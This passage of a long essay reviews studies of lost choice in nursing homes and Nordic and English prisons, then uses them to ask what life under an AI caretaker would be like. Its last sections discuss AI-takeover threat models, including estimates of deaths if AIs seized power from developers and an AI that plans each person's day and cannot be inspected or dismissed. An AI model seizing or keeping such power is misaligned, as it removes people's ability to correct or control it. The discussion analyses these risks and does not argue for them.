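Schulz's result is especially useful because it separates choice from predictability, which go together in nearly every other setting. Someone who decides when visitors come also knows when they are coming. Goffman's tuberculosis patients, and the prisoners whom Sykes described waiting for unexplained decisions, had lost both, and uncertainty may have caused part of the harm. A custodian could remove that part by telling people in good time what would happen, while still making every decision. However, the groups had only about ten people each, so Schulz could easily have missed a moderate extra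 benefit from choosing. The study also tested only visits from students, and knowing in advance might be a good substitute for control over an afternoon but a poor one for control over where one lives.

Schulz and Barbara Hanusa (1978) assessed the residents again 24, 30 and 42 months after the visits had stopped. Staff ratings of health and of "zest for life" had fallen steeply among the residents who had been able to control or predict the visits, the same people who had benefited from the experiment. The other residents' ratings had stayed about the same.

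Rodin suggested in 1983 that losing control might do more harm than never having had it, and the decline among Schulz's residents fits her suggestion. Schulz and Hanusa compared these residents with Langer and Rodin's, whose gains seemed to persist. The residents on the fourth floor in Connecticut had been told that they were capable of running their own days, which remained true after the researchers left, whereas Schulz's residents had improved because of visits that then stopped. The explanation is plausible, but it was devised after the fact to fit two small experiments. The decline also occurred in the group that could predict the visits but not control them, so losing a valued friend may explain it better than losing a choice.

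Whatever its cause, the decline is evidence against the idea that a few months of choice do lasting good or, at worst, have no lasting effect. It also matters for asylum and prison reform, because ward councils and privileges often depended on one enthusiastic doctor or governor and could end when that person left.

### Help, choice and animals

Avorn and Langer (1982) studied well-meant help by giving nursing-home residents a simple jigsaw puzzle over several sessions. Staff directly helped some residents, only encouraged others, and left a third group alone. On a test afterwards, the residents staff had helped did worse than before, and those they had only encouraged did better. The researchers assigned residents to groups at random, so illness can't account for the difference. The helped residents had less practice at fitting pieces together alone, which may be the whole explanation. Even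 so, the experiment illustrates Martin's argument about the efficient hospital on a very small scale, with no unkindness involved. Johnson and Rhodes add that staff rarely encourage residents to be independent, and that residents see other people's helplessness all day and may copy it.

Later studies of choice in homes for the elderly have mostly had results similar to Langer and Rodin's. Johnson and Rhodes cite two examples, Stirling and Reid (1992) and Skea and Lindesay (1996), but neither isolates the effect of choice as well as Schulz did. Stirling and Reid encouraged nurses to let patients take part in their own care, which changes the relationship between nurses and patients as well as who decides. Skea and Lindesay compared two models of residential care for people with dementia, and models of care differ in many ways besides how much choice they allow.

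A smaller test stayed closer to the Connecticut procedure. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* reports that 14 residents heard a message about control, choice and responsibility and got real opportunities to exercise them, while another 14 heard about the home's commitment to caring for them. The residents' own reports confirmed that the two groups experienced different treatment. That check matters because people who have long gone without choices may not notice when they are given some.

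The Eden Alternative is a larger programme that brings plants, animals and children into nursing homes to make them less like hospitals. Coleman and colleagues (2002) found "no beneficial effects" on cognition, everyday functioning or survival. Observers on site thought the change had been good for many staff and residents, and Coleman's team suggested that a longer follow-up might show more. Langer and Rodin's strong results in Connecticut were for other outcomes: mood, alertness and taking part. A livelier home could improve mood without improving memory, so the two sets of findings don't really conflict, and comparing them doesn't show that plants help only when residents look after them. The lack of a survival benefit in the Eden study does weaken the case for generalising from the Connecticut death figures.

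Most of these experiments changed how much choice residents had over routine matters, and none gave them a say in whether they lived in the home, what it was for or who ran it.

### Prisoners who say they don't value choice

Nobody seems to have run an experiment like Schulz's retirement-home study in a prison. The closest research on prisoners' wellbeing is a questionnaire survey by Jolene van der Kaap-Deeder and colleagues (2017), *Choosing when choices are limited*. It asked prisoners in Belgium how much choice they felt they had in daily life, how far they could act as they wanted, and how good their lives were. Those who reported more choice also reported more autonomy and a better quality of life.

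Van der Kaap-Deeder's team worked from Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory. It holds that people need to feel that their actions are their own, somewhat as they need company, whether or not they would say they want that feeling. So the team also asked the prisoners how much they valued choice. Choice was linked to wellbeing even among those who said it did not matter much to them.

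If that is right, a prisoner's resignation is not evidence that prison has stopped hurting him, because a person can be worse off without something he no longer wants. The same applies to Barton's patients.

But the survey can't show that choice makes prisoners better off. Prisons hand out choice as a reward, as Goffman described, so men who are coping well and keeping out of trouble get better jobs and more time out of their cells. Their wellbeing would then come before the choices. The survey also measured choice as prisoners perceived it, and a depressed man may not notice options that the man in the next cell uses every day. And a well-run wing probably has more choices, kinder officers and less violence. To separate these explanations, a prison service would have to introduce a new choice on randomly selected wings and question everyone before and after. This is feasible because prisons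 often change their rules anyway.

The prisoners' indifference also may not mean that they had no use for choice. A man who says he doesn't care about choosing may have given up on it, or may be protecting himself from disappointment, as some long-stay patients probably were.

### Three months in an Amsterdam remand prison

In *Reduced Self-Control after 3 Months of Imprisonment*, Meijers, Harte and colleagues (2018) used computer tests to measure the abilities of 130 men in their first week at a remand prison in Amsterdam. Three months later they repeated the tests with the 37 men who were still there and willing. They expected the men to do worse because prison gives people little activity or company and few decisions to make.

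The men's results changed on three of six tests. They took more risks, a large effect, in a gambling game where they staked points on whether a computer had hidden a token under a red or a blue square. Their reaction times in a simple button-pressing task became more erratic, which psychologists treat as a sign of poorer attention. They got better at a planning puzzle in which they moved coloured balls into a set pattern. Their working memory and their ability to switch between rules or stop an action on a signal did not change reliably.

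Meijers and colleagues played down the improvement in planning because people usually do better at a puzzle the second time. They argued that practice should have improved the other scores too, so the true decline in attention and self-control might be larger than the scores showed. This argument is sound for attention but less convincing for the gambling game, where there is no reason to expect practice to make people bet less. A man who was wary in his first week in jail, with a stranger and an unfamiliar tablet, might well have bet more the second time because he knew the game.

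The study had no comparison group. Testing men of similar age and background outside prison, twice and at the same interval, would have shown how much scores drift without imprisonment and resolved much of this uncertainty. The 37 who remained also included more violent offenders than the men who had left, although the two groups had scored alike at the start. Remand prisoners are waiting for trial, and often sleep badly and fear the verdict, all of which can make it harder to concentrate.

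The researchers suggested that self-control might weaken in prison from disuse, because rules and staff control much of what a man would have to control himself outside. This resembles Haney's prisoner who relies on an officer's presence to keep him out of fights. But the men were also sedentary and isolated, so the tests can't separate the effects of having few decisions to make from those of too little exercise, sleep and conversation. The planning result is also hard to explain if lost choice is the main cause, because planning is the ability one would most expect to fade in people who no longer plan their days.

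*Exploring the effects of incarceration on decision-making processes* (Rambaud, Veeckman and colleagues, 2024) describes a Belgian project that follows one group for a year after they enter prison and another for a year after they leave, testing each group four times while recording electrical activity in the brain. In early results, learning rates and the brain's processing of rewards and punishments changed over the first months inside, a short time compared with the decades that produced institutionalization in the asylums. The prisoners were also kinder to fellow prisoners and former prisoners than to people who had never been in prison. These results test something like Clemmer's prisonization more sharply than most of the questionnaires did, but they concern loyalty and reward and don't show whether people had lost the habit of deciding.

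### The feeling of being the one who acts

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and their effects. It seems the right thing to measure if losing choice harms people by making them feel that nothing they do matters. The link with prison was still a proposal in 2023, when Driessen, Dirkzwager and colleagues reviewed the evidence on autonomy in prison and the laboratory work on agency in *How restrictions of choice affect the sense of agency*. They called for research into when imprisonment weakens the sense of agency, since released prisoners have to organize their own lives again.

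The laboratory work relies heavily on an effect called "intentional binding". Participants watch a hand sweep round a clock face and press a key whenever they like, and a moment later they hear a tone. They then report where the hand was when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone. They tend to place the press a little too late and the tone a little too early, so the two seem closer together than they were. If a magnetic pulse to the brain makes the finger move instead, this compression disappears or reverses. Researchers use the effect as an implicit measure of agency, because participants judge only time and don't know that their sense of control is being measured.

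Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, used this measure to study obedience. Participants either chose freely whether to harm another person for a small gain or were ordered by the experimenter. Under orders, both the binding and the brain's response to the tone that followed their action were weaker. Acting on orders looked more like having one's hand moved than like acting deliberately.

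A Belgian preprint, *How prison shapes inmates' sense of agency and outcome processing*, used the same kind of task in prisons with different levels of coercion. Prisoners and free people could take money from a partner to increase their own earnings, sometimes freely and sometimes on orders, while researchers recorded their brain activity. Prisoners had a weaker sense of agency than the free participants when they chose freely, but a stronger one when they obeyed orders. Prisoners in open prisons, where conditions are less restrictive, had an intact brain response to the results of their actions.

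The weaker agency in free choices is the closest experimental result to the loss of initiative Barton described, and it was measured without a questionnaire. The stronger agency under orders is harder to explain. People who obey all day may come to treat an order as an ordinary reason to act and no longer feel it as an interruption. Or the prisoners may simply have responded in much the same way in both conditions, perhaps because they did not take the experiment very seriously.

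The preprint's design also includes no measurements from before prison. People who feel less responsible for what they freely do might be more likely to end up in prison, and prison authorities choose who goes to open conditions, generally picking people they trust. The difference between prisoners in open and closed prisons may therefore have existed before either group arrived. A study that tested the same prisoners when they entered prison and again after a transfer to an open prison would address both problems.

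Soldiers offer a partial check because they too live under orders, though most volunteered. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* compared several military groups with civilians on this kind of task. Only the civilians and the senior cadets, who were well into officer training, felt less agency under orders than when they chose. The other soldiers showed no such difference, which seems similar to the prisoners' pattern. If frequent orders alone removed this difference, senior cadets should have lost it too, so what a person learns to expect of himself within the hierarchy may matter more than how many orders he gets. Yet *Neural correlates of the sense of agency* (2025), a brain-imaging comparison, found that both soldiers and civilians had less agency when following orders, with no reliable difference between the groups. It concluded that people's daily environment has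 little influence on how the brain handles such decisions. The evidence that living under orders reshapes the sense of agency is therefore inconsistent, and how long any change would last is a further question.

Losing choice doesn't always affect the timing measure. In *Intentional action and limitation of personal autonomy*, Antusch, Custers and colleagues (2021) ran three experiments with the clock in which participants had full, partial or no freedom to select and time their key presses. The binding was moderate to strong in every condition, and restricting participants made no difference to it, though they said they felt less in control when restricted. In the doctoral thesis *On how we experience ourselves as intentional agents* (2021), Antusch concluded that starting a movement oneself seems to be enough for the binding to appear.

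Others have found the opposite. In one experiment the binding was strongest when people could choose among seven buttons, weaker with three and weakest with one. *Choice effects on temporal binding of action and outcomes* suggests that results may disagree because people differ in how far they think of an action in terms of its consequences, and because experimenters have asked for the time estimates in different ways. Marika Mariano and Laura Zapparoli's meta-analysis covered 21 studies with more than a thousand participants. According to Fundação Bial's *Did you know that the control you feel influences your action?* (2025), they concluded that freedom to act and the emotional meaning of the outcome work together. That would help to reconcile Antusch's results with Caspar's, since people can more easily be indifferent to a meaningless tone than to another person's pain. Some psychologists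 doubt that binding measures agency in particular and think it may reflect how people perceive any cause and effect.

What Antusch's participants said did not match how they judged time. This matters for institutionalization because a person can know that somebody else is in charge while the mental processes behind his own actions work as before. As with the prisoners Levenson studied, a correct belief that other people are in control is not evidence of damage. To show damage, researchers would have to find that people still feel they are not the ones acting after they get the choice back. The preprint on Belgian prisoners comes closest, since its participants felt less agency even in trials where they chose freely. But those trials took place in prison, and the free choice lasted a few seconds.

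### Choosing the goal and choosing the details

None of this work distinguishes between kinds of choice. A group at Utrecht University tried to do so in *A functional analysis of personal autonomy* (Zhang, Sankaran and Aarts, 2023), which divides any decision to act into what to do, when to do it and how to do it. In their experiments, taking away any one of these reduced people's sense of agency, and in work settings it also reduced their motivation to pursue the goal. Whether another person or an artificial intelligence imposed the restriction made a negligible difference.

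Vernhout, Marien and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of restricting 'what', 'when' and 'how' decisions on experienced agency*, tested the same idea with institutions restricting the choices. They recruited 150 people online, three-quarters of them women and most of them British, and showed them everyday situations such as planning a holiday, organizing a party or improving their health. For each situation, a picture showed whether the participant or an institution made each of the decisions about what, when and how. An employer might fix the dates of a holiday but not the destination, and a government might let people decide where they go but make them take the train. Everyone saw all eight combinations in each of five situations and rated from 1 to 7 how free, in control, restricted and responsible they would feel.

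A second experiment used 95 Dutch students and three situations. Half of the students also read that once they reached the goal, they would be completely free to enjoy it as they liked. The table gives the average drop in the agency score when the institution, rather than the participant, made a decision.

| Decision the institution made | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What to do | 1.93 | 1.95 |
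| How to do it | 1.61 | 1.56 |
| When to do it | 1.37 | 1.20 |

In both experiments, losing the choice of goal did the most harm, and the harm grew as the institution took over more decisions. For a minority of participants in the first experiment, losing control over timing mattered most. Promising freedom afterwards did not change the average score. Having someone else set the goal hurt slightly more with the promise than without it, but the difference was too small to mean much.

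The ranking supports the view that self-direction matters more than routine choice, but the sizes of the effects weaken that support. When an institution sets the goal and leaves the rest to the person, the sense of agency falls by about 1.9 points. When it leaves the goal to the person but dictates the timing and method, the sense of agency falls by about 3 points, or 2.8 in the second experiment. By these figures, someone who is told to improve his health but can do it in his own way and time would feel more like an agent than someone who chose that aim himself but must follow a prescribed programme at fixed hours. Vernhout and colleagues conclude that an institution that has to restrict one part of a decision can partly make up for it by freeing another.

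An asylum that set every goal might thus keep its patients feeling fairly free by letting them settle the details, which is roughly what Goffman thought staff were doing when they granted privileges. *I decide for myself. I'm like the boss of myself* shows how much such details can matter, through interviews with prisoners in a low-security Norwegian prison that had begun letting them buy and cook their own food. The prison still decided where they lived, but they could choose what to cook, when and how. Food was one of the few areas in which they could make decisions, and several described the change as an important gain in freedom.

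That example shows the main limit of the Utrecht scenarios as evidence about self-direction. In these experiments, "what" means the goal of a single undertaking, such as a holiday or a party. Self-direction concerns which undertakings a person's life will contain, and a prisoner who picks a recipe chooses a goal but gains no say in that. The experiments don't show whether goals also matter more than details at this larger scale. One might expect the effect to be even stronger there, but it may not hold if a day full of small, freely chosen goals is enough to make most people feel that they run their own lives.

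The answers were also predictions, made in a few seconds by people who had not lost any control themselves. Participants saw a picture showing who controlled each decision and were then asked how restricted they would feel, so many may have roughly counted the boxes marked "institution". That would explain why the three decisions account for two-thirds of the variation in the answers, an unusually high share for a study of feelings. Vernhout and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have fixed attention on who controlled what, and that this could have hidden an effect of the promise of later freedom. The recruitment platform had also screened out people whose mental health problems seriously affected their daily lives, so the sample excluded the kind of people who filled the asylums.

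How people imagine a restricted holiday is some guide to what they resent at first, but a much poorer guide to what happens to them after years of restriction. The asylum records suggest that resentment fades, and the nursing-home experiments suggest that something closer to liveliness than to contentment may fade too. An experimenter would have to let some residents set their own aims for years, while others chose only their mealtimes, to find out whether losing one's goals does more lasting harm than losing routine choices. No institution has agreed to that, and residents who could set their own aims might choose to leave.

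## Comfortable custody: open prisons and an AI caretaker

Norway's open prisons come closer than the old asylums did to taking away only people's say over their lives. An open prison has low security, few physical barriers and decent living conditions, but the state still decides that people must be there. According to *A prison without walls* (Shammas, 2015), about a third of Norway's prisoners are in open prisons, where they have more freedom of movement and more meaningful work than other prisoners.

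### Prison Island

Victor Shammas, a sociologist at the University of Oslo, spent three months at an open prison for 115 men that he called Prison Island. For his master's thesis, *The Pains of Freedom* (2012), he interviewed fifteen of the men, observed daily life and had dozens of conversations with inmates and staff. Most of the men lived in small wooden houses and ran their own households. They farmed, worked in the forest or took courses. He wrote in a 2014 article, *The pains of freedom*, that they could also move about with few restrictions.

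Shammas found that these relaxed conditions caused their own kind of distress, which he named after Sykes's pains of imprisonment. The Cambridge criminologist Ben Crewe describes several of these pains in *Inside the Belly of the Penal Beast* (2015). A man who spends his days in town and his nights in prison may be confused about whether he is free. Seeing more of his family can make him feel more powerless. He has to resist drink, drugs and new relationships that a prison wall once kept out of reach. Prisoners may also feel worse off as they gain more goods and services, because they come to expect more.

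Fifteen interviews in one prison can show that such pains exist, but not how common they are or whether the men would have preferred a cell. Most of these pains, such as feeling torn between town and prison, depend on ordinary life being close by. The strain of policing oneself comes instead from knowing that lapses are punished, so any custodian that watched people and punished lapses could cause it. Shammas concluded that the island was exceptional but still committed to security, control and punishment.

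### Norway compared with England and Wales

Crewe led a larger study of whether Nordic prisons are as humane as their reputation suggests. His team surveyed 806 prisoners in England and Wales and 276 in Norway, and scored their answers from 1 to 5, with higher scores for better experiences. In *Punishment and Imprisonment in the Nordic Countries*, Crewe (2019) reports that prisoners in Norway scored higher for safety (3.82 against 3.28), for autonomy (3.22 against 2.68) and on most of the other measures. The gap in autonomy was as wide as the gap in safety, so Norway's prisons differ in how much they control prisoners as well as in how safe they are.

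The answers to individual questions show which complaints remain. The figures are the percentages of prisoners who agreed with each statement, and the statements are shortened here.

| Statement | England and Wales | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| I feel cared about most of the time | 29 | 60 |
| My experience here is painful | 39 | 23 |
| The prison is trying to take away my self-respect | 40 | 24 |
| My conditions are too restrictive | 53 | 34 |
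| To progress, you have to jump through hoops | 67 | 50 |
| I can't influence or understand decisions about me | 56 | 42 |
| I feel cut off from the outside world | 66 | 56 |
| My time here feels very much like a punishment | 68 | 58 |

Complaints of pain and of attacks on self-respect were about two-fifths less common in Norway. Complaints about having to jump through hoops and about unaccountable decisions were only a quarter less common, and more than half of the Norwegian prisoners still felt cut off and punished. Kinder treatment seems to relieve humiliation more than it relieves the feeling that someone else is in charge, but complaints about restrictive conditions were also more than a third less common. The question about decisions combines influence and understanding, so a man who agrees with it may want a say or only an explanation. Schulz's study of nursing-home visits suggested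 that knowing what will happen can help as much as deciding it.

*Feeling (un)safe in prison* (Martens and Crewe, 2024) analysed how safe prisoners felt, using 984 of the questionnaires from the same research, along with interviews with 199 prisoners. Prisoners felt safer if they got on well with staff and other prisoners, saw fewer problems with drugs and were in an open prison. After Martens and Crewe allowed for these factors and a few personal characteristics, the difference in how safe prisoners felt in the two countries almost disappeared.

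In interviews, prisoners in the two countries meant different things by "safe". Prisoners in Norway took it for granted that nobody would stab them and that staff would step in. One said he would have worried more without the surveillance. Many English and Welsh prisoners called themselves safe if they could avoid trouble by staying alert. They had lowered their standard to fit the place, so comparing the two countries' scores probably understates how much safer Norway was. The same could happen with any question about how content people are with a life they can't leave.

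In *Nordic penal exceptionalism* (2022), Crewe's team attributed Norway's better results mainly to its open prisons, which are better and more widely used than those in England and Wales. Closed prisons in the two systems were more alike. According to Elena Larrauri's review of the research for Jotwell, about half of sentenced prisoners in Norway spend some time in an open prison, against 5 per cent in England and Wales.

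Mjåland, Laursen and colleagues compared open and closed prisons directly in *Contrasts in freedom* (2021), which draws on the survey of all 1,082 prisoners. They found similar pains in both, but milder ones in open prisons. In Norway, the five worst problems were the same in each:

- missing somebody
- missing social life
- feeling that one has let family or friends down
- thinking the sentence unfairly long
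- feeling that one's life is being wasted

Open prisons may not be the only reason the pains are milder. In England and Wales, prisoners must be low-risk and within two years of release to enter one, so they already have less to be unhappy about when they arrive. The list of top problems is more informative than the difference in severity. Four of the five come from separation from other people or from the conviction and sentence, and an AI that left families together and convicted nobody would cause none of those four. Only the fifth, the feeling of a wasted life, could easily persist without separation or a conviction. Long-sentence prisoners in England had ranked other people's rules and orders fourth, but no such complaint reached the top five in Norway.

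Other Nordic research also finds that people in humane prisons still feel imprisoned. An article in Inquest reports that most people who answered a survey at Halden, a high-security Norwegian prison, liked having a cell to themselves, but many pointed out that it was still a prison. *Theoretical and empirical limits of Scandinavian Exceptionalism* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion from interviews with 76 prisoners and 47 staff in Denmark. *Navigating the ‘pains of freedom’ in open prisons* (2026) applies Shammas's idea to Leira, a small Norwegian open prison whose inmates are unusually content. However, feeling imprisoned is partly just an accurate belief, so a contented man who says he is in prison is not thereby reporting a harm.

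### Tightness

*Depth, weight, tightness* (Crewe, 2011) uses "tightness" for the control that remains when prisons become gentler. Crewe distinguishes it from "depth", the distance between prison and outside life, and "weight", the oppressiveness of daily treatment. A prison is tight when it constantly assesses people and expects them to manage their own behaviour to fit the assessments. He based the idea mainly on research in English men's prisons, at a time when more than one prisoner in seven was serving a sentence with no fixed end.

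Prisons impose tightness through files and rewards. An English prisoner who wanted the highest level of privileges had to show enthusiasm for his sentence plan as well as obey the rules. Psychologists and officers wrote reports on his attitude, and these could affect his release years later. One man joked on a course about sedating his girlfriend to get her on a plane, and later found the remark in his report as if he had meant it. Another told a tutor that if he met an ex-girlfriend with a new partner, he would say hello. The tutor accepted his answer only when he said instead that he would buy the man a drink and attack him with the glass. Both accounts come from the prisoners, and the staff might have described the events differently.

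Such a prisoner may have more choices than his predecessors. Crewe argues that a tight prison expands autonomy, because staff leave men room to decide and reward them for deciding as the prison wants. One prisoner summed up the change as "softer but shitter". Others said that under the old, strict rules they had at least known where they stood. They also missed having someone to argue with, because they could talk an officer round but could not reach the people who decided on release.

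Counting a person's choices can therefore be a poor way to measure how free he is. If every choice goes on a file that somebody will use to decide his future, having more choices means he is judged more often. But tightness depends on the custodian being able to withhold something people want. English prisoners put up with the courses because they wanted to go home, and a custodian that could not offer release would need another reward to control people in the same way.

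### AI custody in the literature on AI risk

Some writers on AI risk foresee people living well while deciding nothing important. They disagree about how this would come about.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without any AI having to plan it. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Once AI can do these jobs better, a company or country that keeps people in charge falls behind its rivals. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it, but together they remove people's leverage. Citizens might still vote while politicians depend on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and even what the law is.

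In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich or become richer, crime is low and public services work, but people have less and less influence over what happens. The cultural side of this, in which AIs serve as companions, advisers and entertainers, is in their view "not obviously bad in and of itself". In the harsher outcome, absolute disempowerment, people may be unable to afford land, energy or food. Kulveit and colleagues compare people who have lost all economic influence with cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted AI progress.

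In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated how many people would die if AIs suddenly seized effectively all power against their developers' intentions. He guessed that about half of those now alive would die and that extinction was about 25 per cent likely. AIs that cared nothing for people would kill everyone as a by-product of industrial growth. But sparing people would probably slow that growth by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Even a faint wish to keep people alive might therefore be enough to save them, and Greenblatt thought such a wish about 85 per cent likely.

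He stressed that these figures are guesses, and others have guessed differently. One reader put the chance that the AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. John Clark Levin expected either few deaths or extinction, partly because people would fight back. A reply to the earlier post *But why would the AI kill us?* had already put the chance of billions of deaths in a takeover closer to 50 than to 99 per cent.

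Survival on these terms need not be comfortable. An AI with only a faint wish to keep people alive might put them in a shelter while it destroyed the rest of the living world. Or it might scan their brains and keep them as digital copies, which would take even fewer resources. Custody would be pleasant only if the AI cared about people's welfare as well as their survival. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) lists that possibility among the things a conscious superintelligence might do with us. As a "benevolent dictator" it would govern people for their own benefit, and as a "zookeeper" it would keep some of them alive and care for them to an extent.

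The loss of power also has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence with no realistic means of restoring it. People already hand over many decisions to others, and this is not a catastrophe as long as they can change the objectives and the rules or take the authority back. On this definition, a society that let an AI run almost everything but could dismiss it would not be in custody.

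### Which conditions would remain

An AI could impose custody in at least two ways. It could plan each person's day, or it could make only the major decisions and leave daily life alone. The table compares both with the four features of Goffman's total institution and with the other hardships of asylums and prisons.

| Condition | AI that plans the day | AI that decides only large matters |
|---|---|---|
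| One place, one authority | One authority, in any number of places | One authority, in any number of places |
| Living in batches | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Tight schedule | Yes, a personal one | No |
| A single official plan | Yes | Yes, but distant from daily life |
| Idleness | No | Only for those who find nothing to do |
| Loss of family and friends | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Loss of belongings | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
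| Loss of ordinary roles | Most of them | Some, such as breadwinner or official |
| Stigma | No | No |
| Squalor and poor medical care | No | No |
| Danger from other residents | Very little | Little |
| Humiliation by staff | No staff | No staff |
| No way out | Probably | Probably |

An AI with enough computing power could manage each person separately, so it would not need to move people in batches. A personal schedule would suit each person better but would be harder to escape. Patients at St Elizabeths found free places because attendants could not be everywhere.

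Roles are the least certain entry. If AI does nearly all the work, as Kulveit and colleagues suppose, a man may still be a father, a friend and a chess player, but nobody will need him to earn a living. Wing and Brown's patients became livelier when they had more to do, but nobody measured whether it mattered to them that the workshop's products were useful. The results are good evidence that an AI could prevent much apathy by keeping people occupied. They don't show whether people stay lively for decades in occupations that serve no purpose.

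### An AI that plans the day

Suppose an AI wakes Anna when she is sleeping most lightly. It has chosen her breakfast, a morning of pottery with two people she likes, a walk and a concert. It knows her tastes well, and she enjoys nearly everything it plans. If she asks to skip the walk, it pleasantly explains why she should go, and she goes.

Anna's day lacks most of what made asylum wards miserable. She isn't idle or lonely, and nobody humiliates her. Unlike prisoners waiting for unexplained decisions, she knows what will happen. If idleness and isolation caused most of the apathy in long-stay patients, she should not become apathetic.

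Anna would probably become dependent on the AI, as some of the prisoners Haney described did on the prison timetable. She has even less practice at making decisions than a prisoner, who at least has to work out how to get on with his cellmate. After twenty years she might find a day with no plans alarming. Nobody would notice her dependence unless the AI stopped, because nobody will ask her to manage without it, and the disability of institutionalized patients showed mostly when someone asked them to manage outside.

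Whether a disability that never causes Anna any trouble is a harm depends partly on whether she could ever need the ability. She would need it if the AI failed. She would also need it if people wanted to take back control, because people who can't plan their own days are unlikely to be able to plan a government. Their dependence would then help make the custody permanent, even if the AI never intended that.

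Anna might also mind being told what to do, as men serving long sentences in England did even after many years. But those men took orders from officers in a place they hated, so their resentment is only a rough guide to how she would feel about a companion that is nearly always right about what she will enjoy.

### An AI that decides only the large matters

The other kind of AI lets Anna run her daily life. She gets up when she likes, chooses her friends and takes up pottery or drops it. But the AI decides what the laws are, how people use land and energy, how many people there will be and whether anyone settles other planets.

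How much self-direction this leaves depends on which decisions the AI makes. If it also decides which city Anna lives in, what she trains for and whether she has children, she has little more than routine choices, like a patient free to choose between two dresses. If it decides only public matters, she still directs her own life but loses her share in governing the world. That share is already tiny for most people, who have one vote among millions and no say over the laws of other countries. The asylum and prison evidence is about people who could not direct their own lives, so we can learn almost nothing from it about people who run their own lives but not their society.

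There is little evidence about the stricter arrangement, but it is closer to the case. Bunce (2018), in *Autonomy in prison*, interviewed English prisoners who ran workshops for teenagers at risk of crime. Staff let them put their own personality into the sessions but kept control of the script and the final decisions. The men found this frustrating, and one told Bunce it would be like him telling her how to do her PhD. Yet most of what they said was enthusiastic, and the work gave many of them a sense of competence they had never had before. On the whole, they were better off for having interesting work within limits they did not set, although they were comparing it with the rest of prison life.

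Release on parole is a less encouraging example. In *‘Parole is worse than doing time’* (2026), eight people released from *forvaring*, Norway's indefinite detention, described how supervision felt. One of the main themes was "feeling imprisoned despite being free". They largely ran their own daily lives, but an authority still held power over them. Eight people are too few to show how common the feeling is, and all of them had already spent years in prison and could be sent back.

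Parole suggests that how an AI makes decisions would matter a great deal. Suppose Anna must apply to move house or have a child, and the AI decides based on its assessment of her character. She would then have a reason to watch her words, even with friends, and her otherwise free daily life would become tight in Crewe's sense. She would have much less reason to put on an act if the AI followed fixed, public rules. The AI could also patiently explain every decision, which the English prison bureaucracy never did. Anna would then understand the decisions about her but still be unable to change them, and the Norwegian survey can't show how much of the complaint would remain.

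### Where the comparison with institutions fails

Every asylum and prison has existed within a larger society, but if an AI governed everyone, there would be no society outside its custody. Some harms of institutional life would therefore disappear. People could not fall behind a changing outside world, dread release or apply for jobs with a hospital stay on their record. Nor would life be going on elsewhere without them, which is the reason prisoners feel that their sentence is time taken out of life.

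But outsiders also ended the asylums. Ministers planned to close them, newspapers reported scandals, and sociologists could visit, take notes and publish them. Under AI custody everyone would be a resident, the custodian would decide who could inspect it, and there would be no other system to compare it with. A mistake in everyone's care could therefore last as long as the custody did.

Much of what hurt Goffman's patients was the contempt of other people. An AI caretaker might not cause that kind of humiliation, since people don't usually feel insulted when a thermostat ignores them, though they may feel differently about something that talks and understands them. Human staff also limited the institution's control, because prisoners could befriend or outwit them, and an attendant disturbed by what they saw could resign or refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues count this human discretion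 among the main limits on what governments can do, and think that AI would remove it.

Asylums and prisons also held a small and unusual group, whereas an AI's wards would be the entire population, most of them healthy and still living among their families, languages and customs. Nobody would be labelled a patient or a prisoner, and the illness that complicates nearly every study of long-stay patients would be as rare as it is now, so the institutional findings are a doubtful guide to how most people would react. Kulveit and colleagues offer a different comparison, with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists are in some ways more productive than ever while their cultures have little influence on the states around them. This comparison has the advantage of involving whole communities, but those communities also suffered conquest and the loss of their land, so their present difficulties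 can't show what a peaceful loss of influence does.

Children would also grow up in custody. Rodin suggested that losing control does more harm than never having had it. If so, the first generation would be the unhappiest, and later generations might never miss what they had not known. Asylums offer no test of this, because nearly everyone in the long-stay wards had lived outside first.

### Whether such a life could be good

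The case that people could live well under AI custody is stronger than the word "custody" suggests. Few of the complaints in Norway's gentle prisons were about control alone, and many would not arise in a world without sentences or separation. People there might have good health, plenty of friends, and time for music, sport, study and children. Most people in history had no say in how their society was run, yet many valued their lives. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity* describes an AI offering people a virtual world that meets all their needs and desires, as a free and reversible choice. If people can leave, it is hard to see what they lose by staying.

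The main practical objection is that most of these attractions depend on the AI being kind and remaining so. People in its care would have no means of defending their comfort. Today a government that neglects its people risks strikes, desertion and revolt, but Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this leverage as AI replaces their work. They think people who stayed comfortable as they lost influence could later lose their livelihoods too, because nothing would prevent it. In Greenblatt's scenario, people live because the AI is willing to spend a tiny fraction of its resources on them, and a slight change in its priorities could end that. The objection would be much weaker if people could somehow be sure that the AI's goodwill would last.

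A different objection would hold even then. Republican political philosophers argue that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because he lives by the master's permission even if the master never interferes. On that view the relationship itself is wrong, and better conditions can't fix it. Kulveit and colleagues make the related argument that people in the future who can't direct resources to their chosen ends would lose enormous potential, even if their quality of life never fell. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), a work of legal theory, raises the question of what humans would be saved *for*. These arguments won't persuade someone who thinks a life can only go badly if it feels bad at some point. No survey could settle the disagreement, because the two sides could agree on every fact about how Anna feels.

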